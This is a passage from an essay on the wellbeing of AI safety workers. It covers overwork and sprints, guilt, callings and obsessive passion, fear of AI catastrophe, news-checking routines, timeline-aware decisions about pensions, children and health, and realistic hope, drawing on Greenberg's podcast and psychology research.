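Sprints reduce output further when they lead experienced people to resign. If a replacement takes three months to find and then works at half speed for six, the team loses six months of output. A sprint that raises the chance of resignation by ten percentage points therefore loses 0.6 months on average, a third of the lead the sprinter had built up. The field may lose more, because in a small community the replacement often leaves another safety job.

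These numbers support short sprints towards known dates, such as a vote on a bill or the end of a testing window, but not an open-ended sprint towards a date inferred from a forecast.

### Guilt about resting

Many people who accept this arithmetic still feel guilty about not working on a Saturday. Greenberg accepts that guilt can get work done. He borrows a distinction from Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast, between "dirty fuel", such as harshness towards oneself, and "clean fuel", such as interest in the problem or the company of collaborators. Many high achievers rely on dirty fuel, and it often works, but Greenberg argues that it does serious psychological harm and may lead to burnout. He suggests trying other motives on small tasks first, because people are understandably afraid to give up the one that has always worked.

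He also asks what prompts the guilt. Guilt is a feeling of having broken a moral standard, so a person can try to state the standard and check whether they believe it. Few people would say that everyone who could do some good must work 80 hours a week. Another exercise, from the psychiatrist David Burns, is to imagine a dial that controls an emotion and choose a setting. Rodriguez, the interviewer, had felt that her fear was proportionate to the danger, but when she imagined the dial, she wanted the fear set far lower, though not at zero.

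Greenberg offers no data showing that people do more good when they feel less guilty, and his case depends partly on rest improving later work enough to make up for the lost time. Shortly before a known deadline, it might not. A better reason to distrust guilt is that it often doesn't depend on how much a person has done. If someone feels as guilty after ten hours of work as after six, they can't use guilt to decide when to stop. They need another method, preferably one they choose before they are tired.

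### Agreeing on limits before they are needed

The best time to set limits is during an ordinary week. A worker and their manager can write down the normal finishing time, which days are free, what counts as an emergency and who may declare one. For an evaluations team, an emergency might be a company moving a release forward by a week, but not an alarming post about a new model. The manager has to keep to the agreement too, or everyone will follow the manager's example instead. An independent researcher can make the same agreement with a peer.

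Next, the worker needs to decide how much work is enough for one day. Each morning they choose one or two results they can finish, such as a working test script or a draft of two pages, and stop when these are done or at the agreed hour, whichever comes first. Wendsche and Lohmann-Haislah cite the idea that unmet goals stay active in people's minds after work. It may therefore help to spend the last five minutes writing down the next step for anything unfinished. Greenberg recommends keeping all such tasks in one trusted system, so that nobody has to remember them after work.

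Before a sprint begins, the team should decide when it will end, which tasks will wait, and how much recovery time will follow. After six weeks of long hours, a week off and then a week without deadlines seems a reasonable starting point, though no study supports those exact numbers. Like the UN's rest leave, the recovery time should expire if people don't use it. Someone outside the sprint should decide whether to extend it, because people in the middle of a sprint can nearly always see a reason to continue. If a real emergency drags on, the team can split into two shifts so that some people are still rested if the hardest decisions come late.

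A ten-week fellowship has a known end, which makes hard work easier to justify. But fellows often go straight from the final presentation into job applications. A programme could bring the presentations forward by a week and leave the last week free. At a stipend of $5,000 a month, that week would cost about $1,150 per fellow.

Finally, someone has to watch for cycles of overwork and burnout. One of Greenberg's respondents alternated between frantic, anxious work and deep burnout with procrastination, and therapists told Rodriguez that they see this pattern in people who have worked on these problems for longer. It is hard to notice in oneself because each frantic period feels like a response to a real event. A weekly record of hours worked and evenings free of work thoughts makes it easier to see. If a second sprint starts before the person has recovered from the last one, or hours rise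 while finished work doesn't, the manager should postpone the next deadline rather than wait for the person to burn out. If the low period lasts more than a couple of weeks beyond the planned recovery, the person should see a doctor, since it may be depression.

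## Drawing meaning from the work without depending on it

A free evening doesn't help much if a person feels worthwhile only while working. Many people join AI safety because it matters more to them than any other job they could do, and that sense of purpose can help them keep going through dull weeks and rejected papers. It can also leave them with few other sources of meaning when the work goes badly.

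### What a calling gives and what it costs

Psychologists call work a "calling" when a person finds it deeply meaningful, whether out of love for it or a sense of duty. *Calling and the Good Life* (Dobrow, Weisman and colleagues, 2023) pooled 201 papers covering 185,857 people. Those with stronger callings found their work more meaningful (a correlation of 0.61) and were more satisfied with their jobs (0.46). They also had less strain (−0.23), a category that included burnout, anxiety and poor sleep.

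The link between a calling and strain varied widely between studies. In a new setting, Dobrow and colleagues would expect a correlation anywhere between −0.54 and 0.13, so a calling in AI safety might go with much less strain or with slightly more. Most studies surveyed people only once, so they can't rule out that a pleasant job may make people feel called to it. Some questionnaires also count meaning as part of a calling. In one, musicians rate how much they agree that their existence would be much less meaningful without music. A musician who strongly agrees has found meaning, but would also lose a great deal if an injury ended their playing.

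In the best-known study of the downsides of a calling, *The call of the wild* (2009), Bunderson and Thompson interviewed American zookeepers, then tested their findings in a survey of keepers at 157 zoos in the US and Canada. Keepers with a calling identified more strongly with their occupation and saw more significance in it. They were also more likely to see the work as a moral duty, to give up pay, free time and comfort for it, and to hold their zoo to a higher standard. Longreads describes people who volunteer for years and move across the country to get this dirty, repetitive and badly paid work.

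Zookeepers with a stronger calling earned less. In BYU News' *BYU researcher finds meaningful work often requires sacrifices*, Thompson suggests that managers may pay such people less because they know they won't quit. That would be exploitation. But it may instead be that keepers without a calling leave the zoos that pay badly, so mostly devoted staff remain there. A survey of current keepers can't distinguish between these explanations. A calling doesn't always go with lower pay, though. In a survey of laboratory animal staff, those who saw their work as a calling tended to earn more.

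The mechanism Thompson proposes could easily occur in AI safety. A fellow who would accept almost anything to stay in the field has little power to ask for a longer contract or a lighter workload. Parts of the field pay well, so employers are more likely to take advantage of devotion through long hours and insecure jobs than through low salaries. Thompson also found that people with a calling feel moral outrage, not just disappointment, when they disagree with management. A change of research agenda in a team of six may therefore cause a bitter quarrel that a manager used to ordinary offices wouldn't expect.

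### Harmonious and obsessive passion

Robert Vallerand and other psychologists distinguish two kinds of passion for an activity. People with harmonious passion have chosen the activity freely, can decide when to stop, and fit it in with the rest of their lives. People with obsessive passion feel driven to do it, often because their self-worth or acceptance by others depends on it. A person can score high on both kinds in a questionnaire that measures them with statements such as "This job is in harmony with the other activities in my life" and "I have almost an obsessive feeling for this job".

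St-Louis, Carbonneau and Vallerand (2016), in *Passion for a cause*, studied volunteers who helped in local emergencies, in their communities or on humanitarian missions abroad. Among the 108 volunteers in the first study, harmonious passion was associated with more satisfaction and had no link with injuries, while obsessive passion was associated with more injuries but not with more satisfaction. A second study, of 83 volunteers, found the same pattern. Obsessively passionate people also neglected themselves more, which likely explains the pattern.

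The third study followed 77 volunteers over a three-month mission. Harmonious passion predicted better health and more satisfaction by the end, and obsessive passion predicted worse health and more physical symptoms. Volunteers who were obsessively passionate before the mission also brooded more, and brooding was linked to post-traumatic stress.

Because this study measured passion before the mission, the mission can't have caused the differences in passion. But an anxious temperament could produce both obsessive passion and poor health. The sample was also small, with 77 people, so a correlation of 0.30 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.08 to 0.49. AI safety workers seldom injure themselves at work, but they can skip meals, put off doctor's appointments and brood at night, just as people working in a disaster zone can.

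Tassell goes further, arguing in a theoretical article that obsessive passion, rather than stressors as such, produces burnout in humanitarian work. But a survey of 774 Canadian non-profit workers in health and social services suggests that managers can't leave workloads alone and work on people's motives instead. Obsessive passion correlated modestly with burnout (0.25), but the link almost disappeared once the researchers took workload, guilt about work and job insecurity into account. Workload remained strongly and independently linked to burnout.

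Tassell's theory could still be right if obsessive passion leads people to take on too much work, since adjusting for workload would then hide part of its effect. The survey was done only once, so it can't settle the question, but it is another reason to deal with workload first. Harmonious passion was linked to less burnout even after these adjustments, and also to meaningful work, supportive colleagues and a chance to use one's strengths. Meaningful work was also linked to slightly more obsessive passion, so telling staff how important their work is may encourage both kinds.

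### When worth depends on impact

Several features of AI safety work could turn a healthy passion into an obsessive one. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rodriguez recalled an early high from learning something that seemed true, important and widely ignored. Greenberg replied that the idea of having special knowledge about the fate of the world attracts people in many movements, and also gives them meaning and a community. Rodriguez later connected her guilt to a belief that she might be one of the few people who could make a difference. She now finds it more accurate to think that she is playing a part, and that a few extra hours this week won't decide how things go.

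Greenberg doesn't want everyone to give up feeling special, because the feeling lets some people attempt ambitious work. But he also imagines three people knocking one another over to be the one who saves a drowning child. The AI safety equivalent might be two teams hiding early results from each other because each wants the credit.

The danger is probably greater for people who enter the field young. A former lawyer who joins at 40 already knows they can do something else well. Someone who joins at 20 may get their first job, their flatmates and most of their friends from the field, and has no earlier career to compare it with. Progress in AI safety is also hard to see, so people who judge their worth by their impact are relying on something they can't reliably measure.

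Impostor feelings, one of the most common complaints in Greenberg's survey, are a fear of not being good enough and of having got one's place by mistake. Feeling special can add to this fear, although the two seem like opposites. If researchers believe that only exceptional people can help, those who are merely competent will feel like frauds.

Reassurance often fails because part of the doubt is accurate. Someone six months into research lacks skills they will need later. A mentor can help more by writing down in the second week what a fellow at this stage should be able to do, then going through which of those things the fellow can already do. The programme can also tell each fellow what in their application persuaded the selection panel. Each takes little effort, though no trial has tested them in this setting.

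Failure is harder to bear when it threatens a person's sense of worth as well as their plans. A psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety describes, with details changed, a student who thought about the field all the time, burned out, and then became depressed because he could no longer work on it. Another client applied to many organisations after graduating, was rejected by all of them, and sadly took a job elsewhere to pay his bills. Dobrow and colleagues expect stress, regret and frustration in people who have a calling but can't follow it.

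Even good researchers should expect failures. Suppose a strong researcher's projects succeed one time in four and a weaker researcher's one time in eight. The chance of four failures in a row is

0.75⁴ = 0.32 for the strong researcher, and 0.875⁴ = 0.59 for the weaker one.

Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should now put their chance of being the strong one at 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.59), or about 35%. A bad run is a good reason to ask for advice and perhaps change projects, but it's weak evidence about ability and no evidence about worth. The success rates here are invented, and real projects differ in difficulty, which makes a bad run even harder to interpret.

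### Preparing before a project fails

Preparing is easiest while the work is going well. Apart from the outside role, the following steps take a few hours, and doing them early matters more than their order. Nobody has tested them together.

One way to depend less on work for meaning is to find out what else you value. Greenberg's approach, which he calls "valuism," is to work out what you value for its own sake, act on it effectively, and balance those values when they conflict. People value many things only for what they bring. A researcher may want a famous employer for the respect, but would want time with a sister even if it led to nothing else. Someone who has described their whole life in terms of impact may find it uncomfortable to list what they value for its own sake.

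When two values conflict, it helps to vary the details until the answer is obvious, then use the easy cases to narrow down the hard one. For example, someone offered a safety job in London might want to stay near her ageing father. Would she go for three months? Would she go for five years if he were ill, or if the job were only slightly better than her present one? Rodriguez recommends then choosing deliberately and acknowledging that the other value mattered. She had wanted to work 80-hour weeks and also to be a mother, and had to grieve for the first wish when she chose the second. In Greenberg's experience, people feel a value more strongly the longer they neglect it, and he thinks this is one cause of burnout. The answer may therefore change, so the list is worth revisiting every six months or so.

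**Having a role outside the field can help.** Lalande (2017) treats obsessive passion as compensation for needs unmet elsewhere, and notes that harmoniously passionate people adapt well when something keeps them from their activity. They turn their attention to other things, so they need interests outside that activity. According to the Illinois News Bureau, the researchers Cardador and Caza associate a healthy calling with a flexible work identity and rewarding relationships in and outside work.

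A role in which other people count on you is harder to skip than a hobby. If you coach a children's football team, for example, the children expect you on Saturday however Friday's experiment went. Football with colleagues is good exercise, but it may end when the job does. Short timelines can make any such role seem pointless. The psychotherapist describes an engineer who left a company working on ageing because he expected AI to either solve the problem or destroy humanity. He also wondered whether he should bother flossing. Someone in that state is better off choosing a role that is useful this week than one whose benefits would come in ten years.

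**Researchers can write down reasons for a project that hold even if it fails.** At the start, a researcher writes half a page on why the project is worth doing, then crosses out every reason that depends on success. They would cross out "This will make models safe" but keep "If the method fails, two other teams can avoid spending three months on it", as long as someone publishes the negative result. They would also keep "I will learn to run large experiments" or "I like working with Priya". If no reasons are left, they may still go ahead, but should know they are taking a gamble. If the project fails, a colleague can go back through the page with them. The exercise doesn't show whether the field as a whole is making progress, which the section on realistic hope covers.

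**It helps to plan a respectable way to leave.** The plan might include three months' savings, the names of two people outside the field who would give a reference, and a date for deciding whether to stay. Setting the date in advance makes people less likely to resign in their worst week. (Leaving a company on moral grounds needs different preparation, which the section on working inside the industry covers.) A real alternative also weakens the bargaining problem that Thompson suspected among zookeepers, because the employer can no longer assume that the person will stay on any terms.

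Programmes can also make leaving easier. They can ask former fellows who now work in hospitals or software companies to speak, and keep inviting them to social events. If a programme reports such careers only as people lost to the field, current fellows will learn that leaving is disgraceful. Some good people who might otherwise have stayed will leave, and a funder may see that as a drawback. But Dobrow and colleagues found almost no link between a calling and how long people stay in a job (0.04, not statistically significant), so devotion may not keep them anyway.

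### Whether moral urgency demands sacrifice

Some people will object that this is self-indulgent. If AI might kill everyone, and one person's work has even a small chance of preventing it, a Saturday spent coaching football looks hard to defend. Societies admire soldiers and doctors who give up far more to save far fewer lives. On this view, the fact that people want to balance several values doesn't show that they ought to.

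Rodriguez raised much the same objection in the 80,000 Hours interview. Greenberg replied that "should" has no meaning unless it refers to a goal or standard, so people have only their own values to go by, though he acknowledged that many philosophers disagree. His reply won't persuade anyone who believes in objective duties, and an employer shouldn't make staff adopt a theory of ethics as a condition of resting.

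He also has a practical reply that people on either side can accept. Even if a demanding moral theory were true, believing it might burn people out and leave them less able to act on it. Having to justify everything by its impact also pushes people to deceive themselves, for instance by claiming they keep their friends because friendship makes them productive. According to *Passion for A Cause*, from Vallerand's laboratory (LRCS), obsessive passion may help a cause to some extent, but it may also hurt it by encouraging extreme behaviour that others find unacceptable. Harmonious passion may serve the cause better in the long run.

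These replies don't show that a balanced life always does the most good. Some people have achieved a great deal through single-minded devotion, although we hear less about those who tried the same and broke down. The objection may be right when a sacrifice clearly achieves something, as when a tester gives up a holiday to check a dangerous model before release.

But people can make large sacrifices without basing their self-worth on the result. A doctor may work through an epidemic and still feel like a decent person when a patient dies. The objection is a reason to give up time, money and comfort when that helps, but not to feel worthless when a project fails. If anything, people who need their project to succeed will find it harder to accept that it's failing, and may keep putting money and time into it.

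Anyone unsure whether they draw meaning from their work or depend on it can ask how they would feel if someone more capable offered to take over their project. Most people would be disappointed, and that's no cause for concern. But a person who would rather see the project done badly than hand it over should talk to someone they trust before taking on more work.

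## Living with fear when the threat may be real

Someone who no longer needs their own project to succeed may still fear what happens if the whole field fails. Therapists developed many of their treatments for anxiety to help people who overestimate a danger, but an AI safety worker may have estimated the danger about right.

### Why weighing the evidence can fail

In a standard cognitive behavioural therapy exercise, anxious people identify the thought behind a fear and weigh the evidence for and against it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Greenberg gives the example of someone whose friend hasn't texted back. They may think the friend no longer likes them. If they remember that this friend is always slow to reply, the thought looks unlikely and the worry eases.

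Going through the evidence works here because the thought was probably false. A researcher who has read about loss of control over AI for three years has already done this, and probably knows more of the evidence than the therapist. If they still put the chance of catastrophe at 15%, going through it again won't calm them, and they may decide the therapist doesn't take them seriously. Greenberg calls the exercise "really unhelpful" in this situation.

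Psychologists who work with cancer patients have the same problem. Cook, Salmon and colleagues (2014), in *A Prospective Study of the Association of Metacognitive Beliefs and Processes*, point out that challenging negative thoughts suits patients poorly when their future really is uncertain. They tested a theory that distress lasts because of how people respond to frightening thoughts, such as by worrying at length, watching for signs of danger or trying to push the thoughts away. Among 206 people with breast or prostate cancer, the beliefs they held before treatment about worry and their own minds explained 14–19% of the variation in distress a year later. Once the researchers controlled for initial distress, these beliefs explained only a further 1–5%, so the study gives the theory modest support.

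*Effect of Psychological Intervention on Fear of Cancer Recurrence* (Tauber, O'Toole and colleagues, 2019) pooled 23 controlled trials with people who feared that their cancer would return or progress. Treatment lowered the fear by 0.33 standard deviations on average, and most of the gain lasted to the follow-up. Therapies that dealt with worry, rumination and attention to threat lowered it more (0.42) than those that dealt mainly with the content of the thoughts (0.24). The two kinds of therapy were tested in different trials, so other differences between the trials may explain the gap.

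Working through the content of a worry can still help. *Association Between Daily Worry, Pathological Worry, and Fear of Progression* describes a treatment in which cancer patients recount their worries vividly and work through a worst-case scenario. People who lie awake worrying often recoil at the most dreadful image and start again instead of working through it. A researcher whose thoughts keep stopping at the same image could try this treatment with a therapist rather than in a team meeting.

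### A fear can fit the facts and still do harm

Some climate psychologists see no reason to treat most climate anxiety as a disorder. Kurth and Pihkala (2022), in *Eco-anxiety*, defend a form of it they call practical anxiety, which is unease about what to do when a choice is new or difficult. They cite experiments in which news stories challenged people's political views. Those who felt anxious looked for more information, and with a more open mind, than those who felt angry. Similarly, a policy analyst who is uneasy about a recommendation might phone two of its critics.

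But Kurth and Pihkala defend this anxiety only when people feel it at the right time and to the right extent. Even fear of a real threat can come at the wrong time and be too strong. If the analyst is still too frightened to sleep after making the phone calls, the fear no longer helps with the decision.

A person can go to the cinema without lowering their estimate of the danger from AI, though people sometimes argue that constant fear is proportionate to the stakes. Greenberg compares the fear with grief. Someone whose parent died on Monday may eat breakfast on Thursday without thinking of the death and be overcome by sadness that afternoon, and nobody would say that they had misjudged the loss at breakfast.

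The estimate may also be wrong. Low mood makes the future look worse, and so can an evening with frightened friends. A person can check for this by recording each week their estimate of the chance of catastrophe by a fixed date, how they slept, and any new evidence. If the estimate rises from 10% to 40% after four bad nights and falls again after a holiday, the changes reflect their mood. Weighing the evidence this way can bring a fear into proportion without anyone pretending the danger is imaginary.

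Research on nuclear worry suggests that a reasonable fear can accompany poor mental health. In *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders*, Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues (2004) asked Finnish school students how often they had feared nuclear war in the past month. The students answered at the very end of the Cold War, in the weeks before the Gulf War of January 1991. The researchers assessed the mental health of 626 of them five years later. Of those who had never feared nuclear war, 24% had symptoms that suggested a common mental disorder such as anxiety or depression, compared with 42% of those who had feared it at least weekly.

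Some of that gap reflects temperament. After the researchers adjusted for general anxiousness and immature ways of dealing with conflict, people with weekly fear had about twice the odds of a disorder, which would raise the 24% to about 39%. General anxiousness was a stronger predictor, and the most anxious group had 4.5 times the odds of the least anxious group. Poikolainen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fear did damage or was an early sign of vulnerability. Less frequent fear had no clear link with later disorders.

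After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, researchers in other countries found similar links. Hajek, Kretzler and König surveyed 3,091 adults that March for *Fear of war and mental health in Germany* (2022). Those who were more afraid of nuclear war were more likely to have probable depression. The researchers surveyed people only once, so depression may have caused the fear. If a team member is often afraid, the team lead has reason to ask how they are doing, whether or not the lead agrees with their forecast.

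### Accepting the danger in order to act

Greenberg's main alternative to disputing a fear is acceptance, by which he means no longer fighting the facts in one's head, without giving up the fight against the danger. He imagines a patient who will probably die within a year but might survive if they do everything right. A patient in denial may skip the treatment, and may also have to keep pushing away the thought of dying. A patient who accepts that they may well die can put that effort into getting treated.

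The useful part of this analogy, which is not a finding from palliative care, is the idea of adjusting one's expectations to match reality. Greenberg gives the example of two people who each have $7,000 in the bank. One had $10,000 and lost $3,000 to a scam, so seeing the balance hurts. The other had $4,000 and received a windfall, so seeing the same balance is a pleasure. An AI safety worker who still measures each day against the safe future they assumed at 18 will likewise keep feeling a loss.

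Acceptance can take a few minutes. The person states the possibility in one plain sentence, such as "I think there's a one in ten chance that AI kills us within ten years." They notice the feeling that follows and let it rise and fall without arguing with it or looking for reassurance. Then they ask whether they can do anything useful about the threat today. If so, they do it or schedule it, and if not, they return to what they were doing. In *Qualitative Evaluation of Cancer Survivors’ Experiences of Metacognitive Therapy*, a patient waiting for a scan described the result of something similar. She expected to be upset, thought that was natural, and felt all right about it.

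The closest test of this approach comes from Sweden. *Experiences of undergoing internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for climate change-related distress* (Lindhe, Berg and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week online programme whose material explicitly did not question how serious climate change is. The exercises dealt with coping and acting on one's values, and therapists sent written feedback each week. In a pilot trial with 60 people, those who took the programme ended up less depressed than people on a waiting list (by 0.87 standard deviations), less stressed (0.76) and less distressed about the climate (0.79). They did about as much for the climate as the waiting group. The programme made no significant difference to general anxiety or insomnia, so it may not help someone whose main problem is sleep.

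Lindhe later interviewed nine participants. Many said they felt much the same about climate change as before but handled the feeling differently. One had replaced "doomsday panic" with "a sober concern". Another had realised that feeling worse did not help the climate. Unhappy participants may have stayed away or kept quiet, because the nine had volunteered a year after treatment and Lindhe had helped write the programme and been one of its therapists. Some of the nine had struggled to find time for the weekly modules, and others had wanted to talk to someone instead of exchanging text messages; AI safety workers might well have both complaints.

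Ways of coping that make people feel better could also make them do less. For *Coping with the climate crisis* (2026), Zauner, Urbild and colleagues surveyed 3,765 people in nationally representative samples from the US, the UK, Australia and South Africa, and asked those in three of the samples to describe in their own words how they coped. People who disengaged from their feelings about climate change were less distressed and less impaired by it, but they also did less about it and had lower general wellbeing and life satisfaction. People who worked on the problem did more and were more distressed. Those who coped by finding meaning were less impaired than people who worked on the problem, but more impaired than people who disengaged.

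Zauner and colleagues expected that people who believed their own actions made a difference would be protected from the effects of distress. They found no such protection. If anything, these people reported slightly more impairment. These findings don't establish cause and effect. Being very distressed may lead people to act, and people with low wellbeing may lack the energy for either distress or action.

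An experiment that shares one author, Johanna Hepp, with this survey gives stronger evidence about cause. In *Identifying coping strategies that regulate negative climate emotions without reducing pro-environmental behavior*, Dreissigacker, Michal and colleagues (2026) showed 313 people an upsetting climate film, then randomly assigned them to find meaning, accept their emotions or distract themselves. Negative feelings fell in all three groups, most with distraction. Afterwards, everyone could do a task that helped the environment but took real time and effort. Those who had looked for meaning were the most likely to do it. People who still felt bad were also more likely to take part than people who had calmed down.

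That is a problem for the claim that acceptance makes people more effective, at least within one online session. The experiment can't show what happens over years, when someone who stays upset may burn out. For now, it seems sensible to use distraction to get through a bad evening, and to follow acceptance with a reminder of what the work is for.

### When checking keeps the fear going

Facing a fear usually weakens it, but reading every alarming story about AI may not, because checking for danger can keep a fear from fading. Greenberg has a friend who is terrified of flying, flies regularly and is as frightened as ever. Before each trip, the friend studies the weather reports, and he cancels or travels another way unless the forecast is perfect. Each safe landing therefore teaches him that flying is safe for people who check the weather constantly, and he never finds out what happens when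 he doesn't check.

Rodriguez recognized that fear of AI differs from fear of flying because flying is safe and AI may not be. Exposure can still teach a researcher that leaving the news unread for three days doesn't make the world more dangerous and that they can bear not knowing, though it can't teach them that AI is harmless. Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of news checks remind people of a danger they already knew about. At that rate, someone who checks 20 times a day learns something new less than once a day, and most of what they learn won't affect their work.

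Therapists help people check less even when the threat is real. *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Fear of Cancer Recurrence* describes a woman who examined her breasts every day because she believed it would help her catch a recurrence early. Her therapist accepted that fears like hers may not be distorted, but still asked her to practise skipping the daily examination. This was one case, and cancer survivors need a doctor's advice on how often to examine themselves. But the distinction between checking on a sensible schedule and checking to relieve fear also applies to following AI news.

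A fixed routine could look like this:

1. List the decisions in your job that depend on news, and how fast each has to follow. A grant-maker may have a month, while someone who tests new models may have a day.
2. Choose one or two sources that cover those decisions, and set times for reading them, such as 20 minutes on Tuesday and Friday mornings. Greenberg himself subscribes to a service that sends one general news story a day.
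3. Agree who will phone you if something needs action sooner. A team can take turns at this, so that one person watches the news each week and the others don't have to.
4. Remove the feeds and alerts from your phone. Replace the scrolling with something that is actually restful, like a walk or a call to a friend, because more work won't meet a need for rest.
5. When you feel the urge to check, write down what you're afraid of missing. On Friday, count how many of those things happened and would have changed what you did.

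The fifth step gives the researcher evidence that the nervous flyer never collects. If the count is high after a month, the routine is too slow for the job and needs another slot. The routine may also do little for people whose fear has other sources. *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* found only a weak link between Czech students' fear of nuclear war and how often they followed news of the war.

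### How soon the danger might come

These lessons come from threats that unfold at different speeds. Nuclear war had no expected date, and climate damage builds up over decades. Cancer patients have scans, and a good result can bring relief for months. People with short AI timelines expect the danger to grow every year, and no test will show that they are safe.

Less checking and more acceptance should transfer fairly well, since neither depends on when the danger arrives. Advice to step back for a while transfers less easily. One of Lindhe's participants had learned to take breaks to "gather energy to tackle things again later", but some AI safety workers doubt there will be a later. Yet even a danger two years away is distant by the standards of the body's alarm system. In a post that Scammell and DivineMango collected, the writer Valentine argues that if survival doesn't depend on what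 you do in the next few minutes, the body's emergency mode doesn't fit the situation.

Many people take their date from a forecast without checking what it predicts. In "Q1 2026 Timelines Update" (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four to four and a half months. For "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would reach a demanding threshold, outperforming a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) in 2047. The two forecasts aren't rival dates for the same event, because the first estimates the pace of progress.

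Someone who hears that powerful AI may arrive in 2029 and concludes that they will die that year is assuming both that it will arrive then and that it will kill them at once. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance of such AI within five years, and a 20% chance that, if it came, it would kill most people within that time. Their chance of dying from it in those five years is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. That is a terrible number, but it leaves a 90% chance that AI won't kill them in that time, so they still have reason to look after their teeth, keep up friendships and plan for somewhere to live.

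### Savings, children and health

A good plan for someone with this fear should be acceptable to them under several AI timelines. For each decision, it helps to ask how much they would lose if the danger came soon, and how much if it didn't.

Take someone of 30 who pays $300 a month into a pension and considers stopping for five years. Stopping frees $18,000 to spend now. At a return of 3% a year above inflation, the same contributions would be worth about $47,000 thirty years after that. If a dollar is worth as much to them in old age as today, stopping makes sense only if the chance that they will ever use the money is below

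18,000 / 47,000 = 0.38.

They would have to be at least 62% sure that the pension will be useless, either because they are dead or because AI has made money unimportant. If the employer matches every dollar, the figure rises to 81%. Few people with short timelines are that sure. Someone who badly needs the money now has a lower threshold, and could reasonably cut the contribution to the minimum that earns the full match. Three to six months' living costs in cash are useful on any timeline, particularly in a field where contracts are short. Borrowing money expecting never to repay it is a bad choice, because it goes wrong in most of the futures the person believes in.

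Deciding whether to have children is harder, because no calculation can settle it. Justis, another writer in Scammell and DivineMango's collection, compares a 2% chance of an AI apocalypse with the lifetime risks of dying in a car crash (about 1%) or of cancer (about 14%), and points out that parents routinely accept such risks. The comparison makes the case for having children look slightly stronger than it is, because most cancer deaths occur in old age, while AI might kill a child. The collection also notes that the argument probably fails for anyone who puts the chance of near-term doom above about 40%.

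A couple deciding whether to have children can start by asking what they would do if AI weren't a concern. If they wouldn't want children anyway, the forecast is irrelevant. If they would, waiting for forecasters to agree is also a decision, because fertility declines in the meantime. They could set a date for deciding, well away from any frightening model release, and write down what would have to change by then for them to say no. Freezing eggs or embryos may give them more time but doesn't guarantee a child. Some couples will decide that a 10% risk to a child is too much, and others that a child's good years are worth having even if they might be few. Both decisions are reasonable, and colleagues should leave the choice to them.

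Health decisions are mostly easier. Sleep, exercise and treatment for depression or back pain help within weeks or months, so they are worthwhile even on a two-year timeline. Vaccinations, dental check-ups and cancer screening may not help until much later, but they take only a few hours a year. Giving up smoking is unpleasant at first but brings some benefits quickly. Only a few choices, such as a painful operation to prevent trouble in 20 years, depend on the forecast, and those are worth discussing with a doctor.

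### When to get clinical help

Whether someone needs treatment depends little on how accurate their fear is. The survey of Chilean climate researchers showed that people can be distressed often but impaired little. Impairment is what may call for treatment, which is why Hepp, Klein and colleagues (2023) built a questionnaire that measures it separately from distress. A person who is often sad about AI but still functions may need only company. Someone who has slept badly for two weeks, can't concentrate, avoids people or has stopped doing things they used to enjoy should see a doctor or therapist, even if their argument about AI is entirely correct. Anyone thinking of suicide needs help the same day.

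It's better to act on the first signs of trouble, such as waking up stressed every day or losing a little motivation, as Greenberg's respondents advised newcomers to do. Therapy, medication, and talking to friends and family were the remedies that people who had tried them were most likely to name as especially helpful, though people who had found them useless may have been less inclined to write about them.

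A client can save several sessions by telling a new therapist what they want: "I've thought hard about this risk and I don't need to settle it here. I want to stop checking my phone at three in the morning." A good therapist can work with that without agreeing about AI. The therapist should still ask about the belief if the client is completely certain of the date of a catastrophe, thinks AI systems are sending them personal messages, or became sure of doom around the time everything else began to look hopeless. In those cases the fear may be a symptom of an illness that needs its own treatment.

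## Keeping realistic hope when progress is hard to see

Most people who are afraid of AI aren't ill. Many of them learn to sleep and work again, and then start to wonder whether their work is getting anywhere. A team lead who wants to give them hope has to base it on evidence, because false hope can keep a team on a project that isn't working.

### What psychologists mean by hope

*Feeling hopeful* explains the psychologist C. R. Snyder's theory, in which hopeful people have a goal, can think of routes to it ("pathways"), and believe they can start along a route and keep going ("agency"). This differs from everyday speech, where hope often means expecting things to turn out well.

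The usual questionnaire scores agency and pathways separately. *Selected Demographic and Temperamental Characteristics of Patients with Lung Cancer* describes a version in which four statements measure agency, four measure pathways and four are filler. People rate each statement from 1 to 4, so the maximum for each score is 16. A researcher who scored 15 for agency and 6 for pathways would be determined but see few ways to reach their goals, and would need new ideas more than encouragement.

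People can also be hopeful in general but hopeless about one part of life, so *Introducing the Bidimensional Model of Hope and its conceptual and methodological utilities* separates general hope from hope in a specific domain. A team lead can learn more by asking three questions about the work than by using the general questionnaire: What are you trying to achieve this quarter? What would you try if your main approach failed? Do you think you could carry that out?

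According to *Hope and Hopelessness*, Snyder's theory puts little weight on expecting success and allows for "re-goaling", or replacing a blocked goal with another. That suits a field where many people think the odds are poor. But the questionnaire doesn't measure whether a person's routes lead anywhere. In a 2002 abstract, reproduced in The Positive Psychology People's *Hope Research*, Snyder reported no evidence of "false" hope under his definition. False hope is a bigger danger in AI safety than in studying for an exam, because a student with a bad plan finds out on results day, while a safety researcher may not find out for years.

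### Constructive hope and denial

Maria Ojala, who studies how young people in Sweden respond to climate change, distinguishes constructive hope, which accepts the threat, from denial-based hope, which comes from believing that the problem isn't serious. *Climate distress and social identity* lists the three parts of her measure of constructive hope: trust in other actors, trust in the efforts of ordinary people, and positive reappraisal, such as noticing that far more people know about the problem than used to.

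In Ojala's surveys of 723 teenagers and 381 young adults, those with more constructive hope did more for the environment, even after she accounted for their values, knowledge and social influences. Those whose hope came from denial did less. In *Hope in the Face of Climate Change*, she also found that high school students had more constructive hope when they felt their teachers respected negative emotions about social issues and talked about solutions. A manager can probably let people voice their worries at the start of a planning meeting without destroying their hope.

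*Hopium or empowering hope?* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) pooled 46 studies and found a similar split. Hope about taking action oneself correlated at 0.40 with engagement in climate action, which included supporting policies and seeking information. Hope that climate change wasn't a problem correlated at −0.40, and hope about climate change in general at only 0.13.

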